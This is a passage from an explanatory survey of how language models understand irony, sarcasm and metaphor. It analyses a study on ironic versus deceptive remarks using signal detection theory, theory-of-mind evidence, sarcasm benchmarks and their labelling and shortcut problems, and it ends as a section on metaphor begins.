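| Grade 3, and the story adds that both singers know it went badly | Yes |
| Grade 3, but Amy is talking to Bob, who was in a bar nearby (two versions, one adding that he knows nothing about the show) | No |
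| Grade 3, but Amy is reporting to a strict director who may dismiss her (two versions, one adding that she doesn't want the blame) | No |

The second column is an answer key inferred from the study's totals. Guo and colleagues scored 80 stories as ironic and 60 as not ironic, and they counted the speaker as believing her own remark in only 20. Those totals are consistent with treating the stories with Bob and the director as attempts to mislead.

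The researchers translated the stories from English into Chinese and had them translated back as a check. Sixty people confirmed that the five grades ran steadily from good to bad. Another 300 native Chinese speakers then read 14 stories each and rated five things on a seven-point scale:

- **Irony:** how ironic the remark is.
- **Belief:** whether the speaker sincerely thinks things went well.
- **Intent:** whether the speaker wants the listener to think so.
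- **Reaction:** whether the listener will end up thinking so.
- **Expectation:** whether the speaker expects the listener to think so.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions each of Gemini, Claude and Grok, and DeepSeek-V3.1. They ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted it as two models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The models gave each answer as a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers then converted all the ratings to yes or no and compared them with the answer key.

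| Accuracy | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Belief | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Intent | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Reaction | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Expectation | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models were better than people at judging what Amy believed, wanted and expected, but worse at judging whether she was being ironic. This is surprising if understanding irony consists of working out those beliefs and intentions.

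### Sensitivity and criterion

Two readers can judge irony with the same accuracy for different reasons. One may find it hard to tell irony from sincerity, while the other tells them apart well but says "ironic" too readily. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that accuracy reflects both how well someone can distinguish two states of the world and how cautiously they respond. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

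The calculation starts from two shares. The hit rate H is the share of ironic remarks that a reader calls ironic, and the false alarm rate F is the share of non-ironic remarks that the reader calls ironic. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

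Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how to compute these measures for several kinds of task. The usual version of the theory assumes that every remark gives the reader some amount of evidence for irony, and that the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, one for ironic remarks and one for the rest. The reader says "ironic" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion shows where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative c means that the reader says "ironic" readily. (Some software reverses the sign, including Böckmann-Barthel, in *Sensitivity index d'*.)

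Suppose reader A has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.60. A's d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4, and c is about −0.95. Reader B has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.30, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, again about 1.4, but c is only −0.16. If half of the remarks are ironic, A judges 67.5% of all remarks correctly and B judges 75% correctly. The two readers distinguish ironic from sincere remarks about equally well, but A loses accuracy by calling too many sincere remarks ironic.

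Guo and colleagues found something similar, and conclude that the models are more sensitive to irony than people but have an aggressive bias towards seeing it. People had a hit rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.38, while all ten models had hit rates of about 0.99 and false alarm rates from 0.67 to 0.78. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.42 for people and higher for every model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 2.07. Bias (c), where a more negative value means a stronger tendency to see irony, was −0.41 for people and between −1.33 and −1.65 for the models.

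The higher sensitivity depends on very few stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed none of the 80 ironic remarks. Because z(1) is infinite, calculating its d′ requires a standard correction that counts a perfect score as half a miss. Grok-4 had the same false alarm rate but missed one remark, and that miss accounts for the whole difference between the two models' d′ values. Grok-4's d′ was 1.81, and two more misses would have lowered it to 1.35, below the human figure. The human figure also pools 300 readers who probably had different cut-offs, and such pooling usually lowers d′.

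### What a simple rule would score

Guo and colleagues think that the models rely on a conflict between the remark and the situation. Their own numbers allow a stricter check than they report. A simple program could call a remark ironic whenever cheerful words follow a bad outcome, ignoring who is speaking to whom. It would find all 80 ironic remarks and accept the 20 sincere ones as sincere, but it would also call the 40 remarks to Bob, the director and their counterparts ironic. Its hit rate would be 1 and its false alarm rate 40 out of 60, or 0.67. With the same correction, its d′ would be 2.07 and its c −1.46.

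Those are exactly Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, and Grok-4's differ by one story. The most natural explanation is that these models were wrong about the same 40 stories, especially as irony ratings for the lies stayed high, though the totals do not prove it. The other eight models had slightly more false alarms, probably because they also judged some of the mildly positive stories ironic. At grade 1, where the performance went smoothly and the audience clapped politely, the models' average irony rating was already 0.38.

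If so, a high d′ here does not show that a model is better at recognizing irony, since a program that ignores the listener would get the best score of all. The very negative c mostly reflects one mistake, which was treating a false remark as ironic even when the listener could not know it was false. A reader with a generally low threshold would also find irony in sincere praise after a good show. Signal detection theory turns the models' mistake into a bias because the calculation groups sincere praise and lies together as non-ironic remarks.

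On the other four questions, the models were more reluctant than people to say that a speaker or listener thought well of the situation, contrary to Guo and colleagues' claim that the models' aggressive strategy extends to these questions. In the paper's detailed results, the models' c on these questions was positive, generally between 0.18 and 1.13, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for people. The exceptions are four values for the Gemini models that look like arithmetic slips. For instance, the paper lists a d′ of −0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the reaction question, but a hit rate of 0.48 with no false alarms should give about 2.45.

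The evidence that models depend on superficial cues is weaker still. Quotation marks, the word "however" and a line break all raised irony ratings, quotation marks the most. But quotation marks affected the models less than people, because the models had already rated the remark almost as high as they could. The effects of the other two cues did not differ significantly between people and models. The versions with Cathy's prediction are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to the echo theory, giving Amy a prediction to echo should make the irony clearer, and it did raise people's ratings. The models' ratings hardly changed, but they averaged 0.93 to 0.95 between grades 2 and 4, which left little room for them to rise.

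Most other tests of irony could not detect the clash rule, because they contain no lies. *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, by Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, uses 56 stories, each with a sincere and a sarcastic version that sometimes differ by one word, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly". On questions about whether the remark was sarcastic, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.30%, people 91.51% and GPT-4 84.82%. The study also asked plain questions about the story, which help to show whether a wrong answer about sarcasm comes from misunderstanding the events. On these, o3 scored 95.55% and GPT-4 89.28%, so GPT-4 had some trouble even with the facts.

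The title overstates the evidence, and Tamás and colleagues decline to claim that o3 outperformed people. They had few human participants, none of them native English speakers, and some may not have known the rules of the sports in the stories. The result still fits Guo and colleagues' findings. Looking for a clash between a remark and the facts works very well when the only alternative to sarcasm is sincere praise, but it fails when the speaker is lying, because a lie also clashes with the facts.

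### Recognising the lie and still calling it irony

When Amy told Cathy that the performance was superb, the models put the probability that she wanted her listener to think well of the show at 0.14 on average. When she didn't want the blame and said the same thing to the director, the average rose to 0.91. People's ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models therefore responded even more strongly than people to the information that Amy wanted to deceive someone.

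But that information had much less effect on the models' irony ratings. In the statistical analysis, the lie lowered people's irony ratings by 2.21 and the models' by only about 0.83. If these are changes in log-odds, as is usual in this type of analysis, a rating of 0.94 would fall to about 0.87 with the models' effect and to about 0.63 with the human effect. Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling" and conclude that models simulate irony comprehension without the mechanisms that people use, in particular the ability to reason about beliefs about beliefs.

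The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the models' irony ratings took too little account of what the speaker wanted the listener to believe, which their intent ratings did reflect. Questions about intent and expectation are also questions about minds, and on average the models answered them more accurately than people did. Amy wants the director to believe her and doesn't want Cathy to, but the clash rule gives the same result for both, because the same remark clashes with the same bad performance. The models may have taken a shortcut here too, because the story says outright that Amy doesn't want the blame. However, their intent ratings also rose more than people's in the version that leaves this out and mentions only the strict director.

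The claim is also strongest for outright lies. Across all 60 stories in which the speaker wants to make a good impression, the models' hit rates on intent ranged from 0.53 to 0.78 and averaged 0.68. If they judged the 20 sincere speakers correctly, they judged only about half of the other 40 correctly. So in many of the stories with an uninformed listener, the models probably misjudged Amy's aim and thought she was joking, which is consistent with a high irony rating. People did no better, with a hit rate of 0.69. The models' advantage in accuracy came from the ironic stories, where they rarely supposed that the speaker wanted to mislead anyone.

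#### How the questions may have caused the result

The models may have used the word "irony" more broadly than the researchers did. Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) point out that an ironist, unlike a deceiver, wants the hearer to work out the speaker's real attitude. The models had to judge how likely it was that the remark was irony or sarcasm, but their instructions did not explain this difference. A model that calls any knowingly false praise ironic would fail the test even if it understood what Amy was doing.

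The instructions also asked the models to make the irony probability consistent with the belief and intent probabilities if the text showed a discrepancy between the literal statement and the speaker's true attitude. A careful reader might infer that a remark intended to deceive should get a low irony rating, but a model could easily have concluded that every such discrepancy, including a lie, called for a high one. The researchers describe no such instruction in the human questionnaire.

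The models gave all five ratings in one reply, with no explanation, and irony came first on the list. A model that follows that order has to rate irony before it has written anything about belief or intent. People also answered all five questions on one page, so the single reply does not by itself make the comparison unfair, but people could look back at the questions and change an answer.

The reasoning variant of DeepSeek-V3.1 helps test this last explanation, since a model that reasons first can consider Amy's intentions before it gives a rating. Its false alarm rate on irony was 0.75, against 0.73 for the ordinary version, and the gap between intent and irony remained. So the order of the answers is probably not the main cause. But both variants received the same instructions, so the comparison cannot rule out a broad idea of irony or a misreading of the line about consistency. Guo and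 colleagues draw no general conclusion about reasoning from this one pair of models.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, show that the wording of a question can change a model's score. In one story from their test of social blunders, Jill has just bought and put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear, and it scored well below people on the test. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered perfectly. It could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it.

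In the same study, LLaMA2-70B, an older model from Meta, beat people on the original blunder questions, where the right answer was always that the speaker did not know. Follow-up tests suggested that its score might reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance rather than real ability. On a separate irony test with sincere remarks as controls, GPT-4 scored above people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B scored below them. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, whereas the newer models made the opposite mistake in Guo and colleagues' stories.

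Translation is a smaller worry because people and models judged the same Chinese text, so a clumsy sentence would have affected both. But ways of teasing, boasting and saving face differ between cultures, and praise after a failure may sound more like politeness in one language than in another. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to other languages. All ten plots also use praise for something that has gone badly, so the experiment doesn't test understatement or ironic blame.

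A follow-up could ask about irony and intent in separate conversations, drop the line about consistency and explain that an ironic speaker wants the listener to see through the remark. If the models then stopped calling lies ironic, they would have understood Amy's aims well enough all along, and the original questions would have hidden this. If they still called lies ironic, Guo and colleagues' account would be much stronger. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or a replication of it.

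### Does understanding irony require theory of mind?

Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the models they tested relied on surface clues or had learned a rough theory of mind from text about what people believe and want. For irony, one surface clue would be a mismatch in sentiment between the story and the remark, which is essentially the clash rule.

The lies in Guo and colleagues' stories separate these two explanations better than ordinary irony stories do, because the clash stays the same while Amy's aim changes. The irony ratings suggest that models use surface clues, while the intent ratings suggest that they have some theory of mind. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model could represent Amy's wishes well enough to answer a question about them and still rely on the clash when asked about irony. Hu and colleagues had already noted that even if models do have some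 theory of mind, it might not produce their interpretations.

Part of the disagreement is about what "having" theory of mind means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same kind of computation. In the paper's analogy, a program that looks up every product in a table may give the right answers without having learned to multiply, and adding the problems it gets wrong to the table would raise its score without changing its method. Models that infer belief and intent more accurately than people have theory of mind by the first standard, but their scores are not enough to show it by the second.

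Hu, Sosa and Ullman also warn that harder tests can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In a well-known test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model must predict what someone who reads the label will think is inside. Several models that passed this test failed when the bag was transparent, which critics took as proof that they had no real grasp of other minds. But when Strachan and colleagues gave such altered stories to 757 people, they also failed on half of the alterations. A model or a person might fail because they overlook that a transparent bag shows its contents, a mistake that has little to do with theory of mind.

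It is uncertain whether people always think about beliefs about beliefs when they understand irony. Nakassis and Snedeker argue that a logical description of irony needs such beliefs, but that this description should not be confused with the process of understanding it. In some circumstances adults interpret ironic remarks as fast as literal ones. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, however, hold that a listener has to recognise the speaker's dissociative attitude. They explain this ability by epistemic vigilance, the alertness that protects people from being misinformed, which listeners direct at the content of the remark, the speaker and the source of the irony. On this view, understanding either Amy's joke to Cathy or her lie to the director depends on seeing the difference between them, so readers who ignore that difference have missed the point of the irony even if they label the remark correctly.

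#### Looking inside the models

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied how models reach their answers as well as the answers themselves. They first compared the scores of 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68). General ability could explain much of this, since larger models are better at most things. But after the researchers allowed for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did.

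Next they borrowed a method from neuroscientists, who find the brain regions people use to think about minds by comparing brain activity during two kinds of story. In one kind, a character has a false belief. For example, a man looks for his keys in the bowl where he left them, not knowing that someone has moved them. In the other, the false information is in an object rather than a mind, such as an old bus timetable that no longer matches the service. The researchers gave 20 models many such pairs and selected the internal units whose activity differed most between the two kinds, up to 1% of all units. They set these units to zero and repeated the tests. As a control, they switched off the same number of units whose activity had barely differed.

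Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than switching off supposedly irrelevant units did as a control. This is direct evidence that the two abilities share some mechanisms, but the additional loss was small. On the scale of the statistical analysis, the loss on pragmatics was 0.30 compared with the intact models but only 0.07 compared with the control, so most of it also occurred in the control. The researchers also could not show convincingly that the loss on pragmatics was greater than the loss in general language ability.

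The shared units may also do something more basic than represent minds. In an additional test, switching them off often hurt the models' ability to track objects as they move from place to place. Stories about false beliefs and stories about irony both require a reader to remember who was where and what happened to what, so a model that loses this ability would do worse on both, whether or not it ever represented a belief.

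One of the four sets of stories that the researchers used to locate units was about communicative intentions, and the models had to judge whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. This task closely resembles the distinction between Amy's joke and her lie, so the units located with it should have mattered especially for pragmatics. But switching them off did not hurt the models more than the control did. The effects came from units located with the stories about false beliefs and with a set about economic games, in which players infer one another's motives. Tsvilodub and colleagues find this puzzling. The set on communicative intentions was the only one in which the models had to give a label instead of the end of a sentence, so the method may have picked out units that help a model choose between labels. If so, the experiment has not yet located whatever the models use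 to tell a joke from a lie.

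## Detecting sarcasm in real posts and in generated examples

Guo and colleagues knew the correct answers for their opera stories because they wrote the situations themselves. But someone has to label a Reddit comment as sarcastic or sincere before anyone can score a model on it, and the meaning of the score depends on who labeled it.

### Who decides that a post is sarcastic

Sarcasm labels are easiest to collect from writers who tag their own posts. Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC) uses that mark to pick out 1.3 million sarcastic comments from 533 million. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) gives SARC's error rates as 1% for sincere comments with the tag and 2% for sarcastic comments without it. If 2% of untagged comments are sarcastic, there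 are more than ten million of them, about eight for every tagged one. The tagged comments are therefore a small part of the sarcasm on Reddit, and probably an unusual one, because writers have most reason to add "/s" when a comment could pass for sincere.

Researchers can also have outsiders label sarcasm. For the Sarcasm Corpus V2, nine annotators judged each of 9,386 posts from online debate sites after reading the post it replied to. Like the labels from Wallace and colleagues' students, these record what readers perceived. For *iSarcasm* (2019), Twitter users labelled 4,484 of their own tweets, with about one sarcastic tweet for every five sincere ones. When crowd workers judged the same tweets, their labels matched the writers' labels with an F-score of only 0.616.

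For *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 188 people to imagine situations with a friend or colleague called Steve and type what they would say. In one, Steve gives a watering can as a birthday present to someone who doesn't own a plant, and a participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Participants then rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and four or six other people rated each reply. The participants called 31% of the 7,040 replies sarcastic, and the other raters 34%.

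The researchers then fine-tuned small language models, training them further on these labelled examples. The models consistently did better with the outsiders' labels than with the writers' own, probably because outsiders and models work from the same words, whereas a writer also knows what she meant. A high score against outsiders' labels shows that a model's labels match those of typical readers, who may themselves have misunderstood the writer.

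More recently, researchers have prompted language models to write sarcastic remarks, labeling each remark according to the instruction the model received. These examples are easy to produce in large numbers, but nobody was expressing an attitude through them, and without a human check they may not resemble what sarcastic people write.

### How well people do with the post alone

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) measured how often readers can tell what a tweet's author intended without seeing the surrounding conversation. Five native speakers judged each of 1,400 English tweets, 200 of which were sarcastic according to their authors. The researchers compared these readers with the best program from a competition on the same tweets, which combined three small fine-tuned language models. In a second task, readers and programs saw a sarcastic tweet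 beside the author's own sincere rewording and had to pick the sarcastic one. Another group repeated both tasks in Arabic.

| | Majority of five people | People individually | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, single tweets (F1 on sarcastic tweets) | 0.613 | 0.523 | 0.605 |
| English, pairs (accuracy) | 97% | 82% | 87% |
| Arabic, single tweets (F1 on sarcastic tweets) | 0.665 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
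| Arabic, pairs (accuracy) | 94% | 91% | 93% |

On the single English tweets, a majority of the five readers recognised 161 of the 200 sarcastic ones but also judged 164 of the 1,200 sincere ones sarcastic. About half of their "sarcastic" verdicts were therefore wrong by the tweet writers' labels. Their accuracy was 85.5%, while a program that always answers "not sarcastic" would have scored 85.7%. The competition program labelled fewer tweets sarcastic, 128 correctly and 95 wrongly. According to the paper, people were better at identifying both kinds of tweet, but by its own counts the program was better on the sincere ones.

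Sarcasm was harder to detect when it depended on context missing from the post. Fifty of the sarcastic tweets required knowledge about the speaker, and people missed 14 of these while the program missed 29. Of 42 tweets whose words clashed with the feeling they implied, people missed one and the program missed six. Human readers took "Wow, work is just so rewarding and fulfilling right now" as sincere, because some people do like their jobs. The program called it sarcastic, perhaps because it had learned that gushing tweets often are. Both people and the program mistook "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" for sarcasm, though its author meant it sincerely.

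Authors' labels can be wrong too. One author tweeted about losing a follower after saying they were unwell and ended the tweet with "Dontcha love Twitter", but labeled it sincere.

Sarcasm is easier to detect when a tweet is paired with its author's sincere rewording than when the tweet appears alone, partly because the rewording restores some of the missing information. Someone who has never been to Accrington, a town in northern England, cannot tell whether "Another gorgeous day in sunny Accrington!" is a joke, but the author's rewording describes the town as "typically wet and windy". Pairs also remove the need for a cut-off between sarcastic and sincere, because one of the two texts must be sarcastic. Readers who differ only in how readily they see sarcasm would therefore score the same on pairs but differently on single tweets.

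Later language models have made similar mistakes. In *Commander-GPT* (2025), a model that reasoned step by step interpreted "the pa welcome center is hopping today" literally, though the post is sarcastic because such places are usually quiet. Another prompting method tended to treat any hashtag as a sign of sarcasm.

### Fine-tuned programs against prompted models

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether large language models given only a prompt could detect sarcasm as well as smaller models trained for the task. It compared eleven large models with eight smaller ones on six collections of posts and comments, labelled by hashtags, annotators or both, or by the people who wrote them. The prompted models generally did worse. RoBERTa, a 2019 model fine-tuned on each collection, reached an average macro-F1 of 71.3 out of 100, and no prompted model outperformed the fine-tuned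 ones across the six collections.

GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, beat RoBERTa by 78.7 to 69.9 on a collection of debate forum posts and by 76.5 to 72.0 on one of tweets, but it did badly on two other collections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large models generalise less well to specialised material. The mix of labels may also matter, since sarcastic and sincere posts were about equally common in the two collections where GPT-4 Turbo won, while only about one post in six or seven was sarcastic in the two where it did badly.

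Gole and Miranskyy's results suggest how the mix could have this effect. They tested models on 3,406 comments from Reddit's main politics forum, half of them tagged "/s", and gave each model the thread as well as the reply. In their sample prompt, two people praise a presidential debate, one can't wait for the next event, and a third replies, "Oh, the suspense is killing me!"

| System | Accuracy on Reddit political comments |
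|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), zero-shot | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.70 |
| Program trained on pairs of adjacent words | 0.77 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.83 |
| Five people, average | 0.83 |
| Five people, majority vote | 0.85 |

A program that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words beat GPT-4 at detecting sarcasm. It had trained on comments from the same forum, so it could learn which phrases sarcastic members there favour, while GPT-4 had only an instruction. The fine-tuned Llama 2 matched the average person. Its half-point lead is too small to mean anything, because it was the best of 216 versions trained with different settings.

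GPT-4's accuracy was 0.70 and its F1 on the sarcastic comments was 0.75. On a balanced set, these scores mean that it recognised about 90% of the sarcastic comments but also called about half of the sincere ones sarcastic. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), where the two researchers work, says GPT-4 identified about 70% of the sarcastic comments, but 70% is the share of all comments that it judged correctly. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 1.3 and c about −0.64, so GPT-4 had the same bias towards irony as the newer models in Guo and colleagues' stories. The bias was stronger in the untrained Llama 2, whose F1 of 0.67 is what a program would get by calling every comment sarcastic.

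This habit lowers scores only a little when half of the posts are sarcastic. With GPT-4's error rates, a model would get a macro-F1 of 0.69 on a balanced set but only 0.51 when one post in seven is sarcastic, even though its ability to tell the posts apart is the same. A fine-tuned model avoids much of this loss because its training examples teach it how common sarcasm is in that collection. Part of its advantage in SarcasmBench may therefore come from having learned that frequency.

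The older systems that Gole and Miranskyy list don't reliably show how much the thread helps. A network given only the comment scored 0.69, and one that also modelled the context scored 0.74, but the two differ in many other ways.

Newer scores on real posts mostly come from small open models. In Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026), *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got an F1 of 0.56 on author-labelled sarcastic tweets and Gemma 3 with 4 billion got 0.37, both zero-shot. BERTweet, a small model trained on tweets and fine-tuned, got 0.70, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. *Small Wins Big* (2026) also found that a small fine-tuned model beat Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

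Few scores on real posts seem to be available for the largest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash outscored native speakers on irony in English television dialogue, so the strongest current models would probably do much better on Reddit posts than GPT-4 did. But no model can recover information that a post leaves out. Even five people voting together scored only 0.613 on isolated tweets.

### Naming the kind of sarcasm

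A yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a model has noticed anything more than an odd tone, so Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, asked models what kind of sarcasm a line contains. They used MUStARD, a set of 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. Half of the scenes end in a sarcastic line. Four annotators sorted these lines into seven types: self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic. For example, "Wow, what an *interesting* outfit you've chosen" is polite sarcasm, and "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" is obnoxious. The models could also answer that a line was not sarcastic.

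Gemini 2.5 had the highest macro-F1 of the models, at 0.37. A fifth trained annotator scored 0.67 against the labels of the other four. The models' accuracy figures are higher, with 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about half of the lines are not sarcastic, so always answering "not sarcastic" would score about 50%. With plain instructions, GPT-4o got 48%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly struggled to recognise that a line was sarcastic. When it reasoned step by step, it correctly identified 91% of the non-sarcastic lines but only 33% of the deadpan sarcastic lines and 6% of the brooding ones. A prompt asking it to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation raised the deadpan figure to 50% but lowered the non-sarcastic figure to 66%. The prompt made the model more likely to label lines as sarcastic, but it isn't clear that it also improved the model's understanding of sarcasm.

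All the models misread one exchange in which Howard lies about why his wife is out, and Raj asks whether she took a walk down Liars' Lane. When Howard doesn't understand, Raj explains: "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The annotators marked this line as not sarcastic because Raj says what he thinks. The models called it obnoxious sarcasm, probably because of the insult and exaggeration.

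The low scores exaggerate the models' difficulties with sarcasm itself. Deadpan sarcasm is defined by its flat delivery, which the transcripts given to the models don't capture. The types are also hard to tell apart, and even the fifth annotator gave only 39% of the brooding lines the same label as the others. A model could understand what a character meant and still lose points for choosing "polite" instead of "brooding".

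### Sarcasm that a model wrote

Good human labels are expensive, so some researchers use generated examples. Majer and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write sarcastic and ironic tweets in the style of real ones. The generated tweets were less varied than the originals, and a larger share of them were easy for a model to learn. They also had a more emotional tone and less language about thinking, such as words for certainty or cause.

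Twelve volunteers, all working in language technology, labelled a mixture of real and generated tweets as ironic, sarcastic or neutral without knowing that some came from a model. They saw irony or sarcasm in 64 of the 70 generated sarcastic tweets but in only 46 of the 70 real ones. For irony the figures were almost equal, at 42 and 44. When later asked to pick out the generated tweets, the volunteers identified only about half of them. So generated sarcasm can look natural and still be more obvious than sarcasm written by people, which makes a test built from it too easy.

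Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, report a far wider gap, with models almost perfectly accurate on generated data and no better than random guessing on natural human language. They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a surface feature that happens to go with the right label in one set of examples. Here the feature is the statistical trace that machine writing leaves. On this view, a model that scores high on generated sarcasm is picking up signs of machine writing without using what the speaker meant.

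Three kinds of analysis led to this explanation. One was of hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes from a text on the way to an answer. Researchers can treat each list as a position in space and see which texts are close together. If a model understood sarcasm, sarcastic remarks should separate from sincere ones in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote them. If it had instead learned to spot machine writing, the separation should appear in generated text and break down in human text.

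Another analysis concerns entropy, a measure of how hard the next word is to predict. It is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next word and the sum runs over all of them. If four words are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, H is about 0.63 bits. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower entropy than human text. Mahato and colleagues conclude that this low entropy is the signature the models exploit.

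These two analyses can show only that a pattern accompanies a model's answers. A causal intervention deliberately changes something and checks whether the answers change too, so it provides the best evidence of the three that a model actually uses a shortcut. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this by switching off units inside their models.

However, low entropy alone does not separate sarcastic from sincere text. If a model wrote both kinds and both were equally predictable, detecting machine writing would not help tell them apart. The shortcut can work only if the signs of machine writing differ between the two labels. This happens when a dataset combines generated sarcasm with sincere remarks by people, or when a model relies on a few stock phrases for sarcasm. The lower variety in Majer and colleagues' tweets makes reliance on stock phrases plausible.

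The chance-level result also does not hold for every model and every kind of human text, because GPT-4 reached 0.70 and the fine-tuned Llama 2 reached 0.83 on real Reddit comments. The shortcut explanation fits best when researchers fine-tune a model on generated examples, since training then rewards any feature that correlates with the labels. A model given only an instruction has not been trained on the dataset's labels, so it could use such a feature only if it already associated that kind of wording with sarcasm.

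Two other findings limit this conclusion. Adding generated tweets to BERTweet's training data improved its F1 on real sarcastic tweets by up to 15%, with gains levelling off once about half of the training set was generated, so the model must have learned something from the generated tweets that also held for human ones. The situations that GPT-4o wrote for Arai and Ren's ambiguous questions also show that generated tests are not always easy.

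### What a benchmark score can show

A benchmark score measures how well a model agrees with one kind of label, on one source of text, with one mix of sarcastic and sincere examples. Researchers usually train on 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. This cannot reveal whether a model relies on a surface feature that happens to predict the label, because the feature is in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an example from the related task of detecting fake news. In one collection of Urdu news, the fake articles were on average 3.4 times as long as the real ones. A small model trained on that collection did very well on held-out articles from it. On a different collection, where fake and real articles were closer in length, the model labeled 99.7% of the articles fake.

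Sarcasm datasets can have the same flaw. In the Sarcasm Corpus V2, a set of forum posts, the sarcastic posts average 42 words and the sincere ones 56, while the tweets in a common dataset of ironic and sincere tweets average 14. A model that learned from the forum posts to treat short texts as sarcastic would label almost every tweet sarcastic. Haroon therefore recommends comparing text lengths by label, training on each of two datasets and testing on the other, and checking whether a model gives nearly all examples the same label.

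Sarcasm varies between datasets, so a model can fail on a new one even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned models on four datasets and found that most did poorly on the others. The debate forum was full of aggressive sarcasm about subjects such as abortion and gun control. The author-labelled tweets were often self-deprecating, like the one about a laptop's control button falling off: "How symbolic for my life." The television scenes and the replies to Steve were mostly friendly teasing. A person who had heard only one of these styles might also struggle with the others.

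The mix of examples matters just as much when somebody uses a detector. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier studies that estimate the usual share of sarcasm at 8% to 12%, far below the 50% in a balanced test. If 100 of 1,000 comments were sarcastic, a model with GPT-4's rates on Reddit would find about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 450 sincere comments. The fine-tuned Llama 2, which matched the average person on the balanced test, would find about 83 and wrongly flag about 143. To do this calculation for their own material, people need the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, not just a single accuracy figure.

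## Metaphor: finding which properties carry over

A program can label a comment as sarcastic without working out what the writer meant. The same shortcut is of little use with metaphor, because knowing that "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" is a metaphor tells a listener almost nothing about the investors. To understand Bob's remark, the listener has to do four things, though not necessarily in this order:

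1. **Notice that the phrase is not literal.** Investors are people, so they can't be squirrels. "The investors are collecting nuts" would be harder, because they might own an almond farm.
2. **Identify the target and the source.** The target is what Bob is talking about, the investors. The source is what he describes them as, squirrels. Nuts also have a counterpart, money, although Bob never mentions it.
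3. **Choose the properties that carry over.** Saving for later does, and having a tail does not. Squirrels also lose track of some of the nuts they bury, which may or may not be true of the investors.
4. **Fit those properties to the conversation.** If Andrew has asked whether the firm could survive a bad year, Bob is praising the investors' caution. If Andrew has asked why it no longer funds anything new, Bob is complaining that they hoard.

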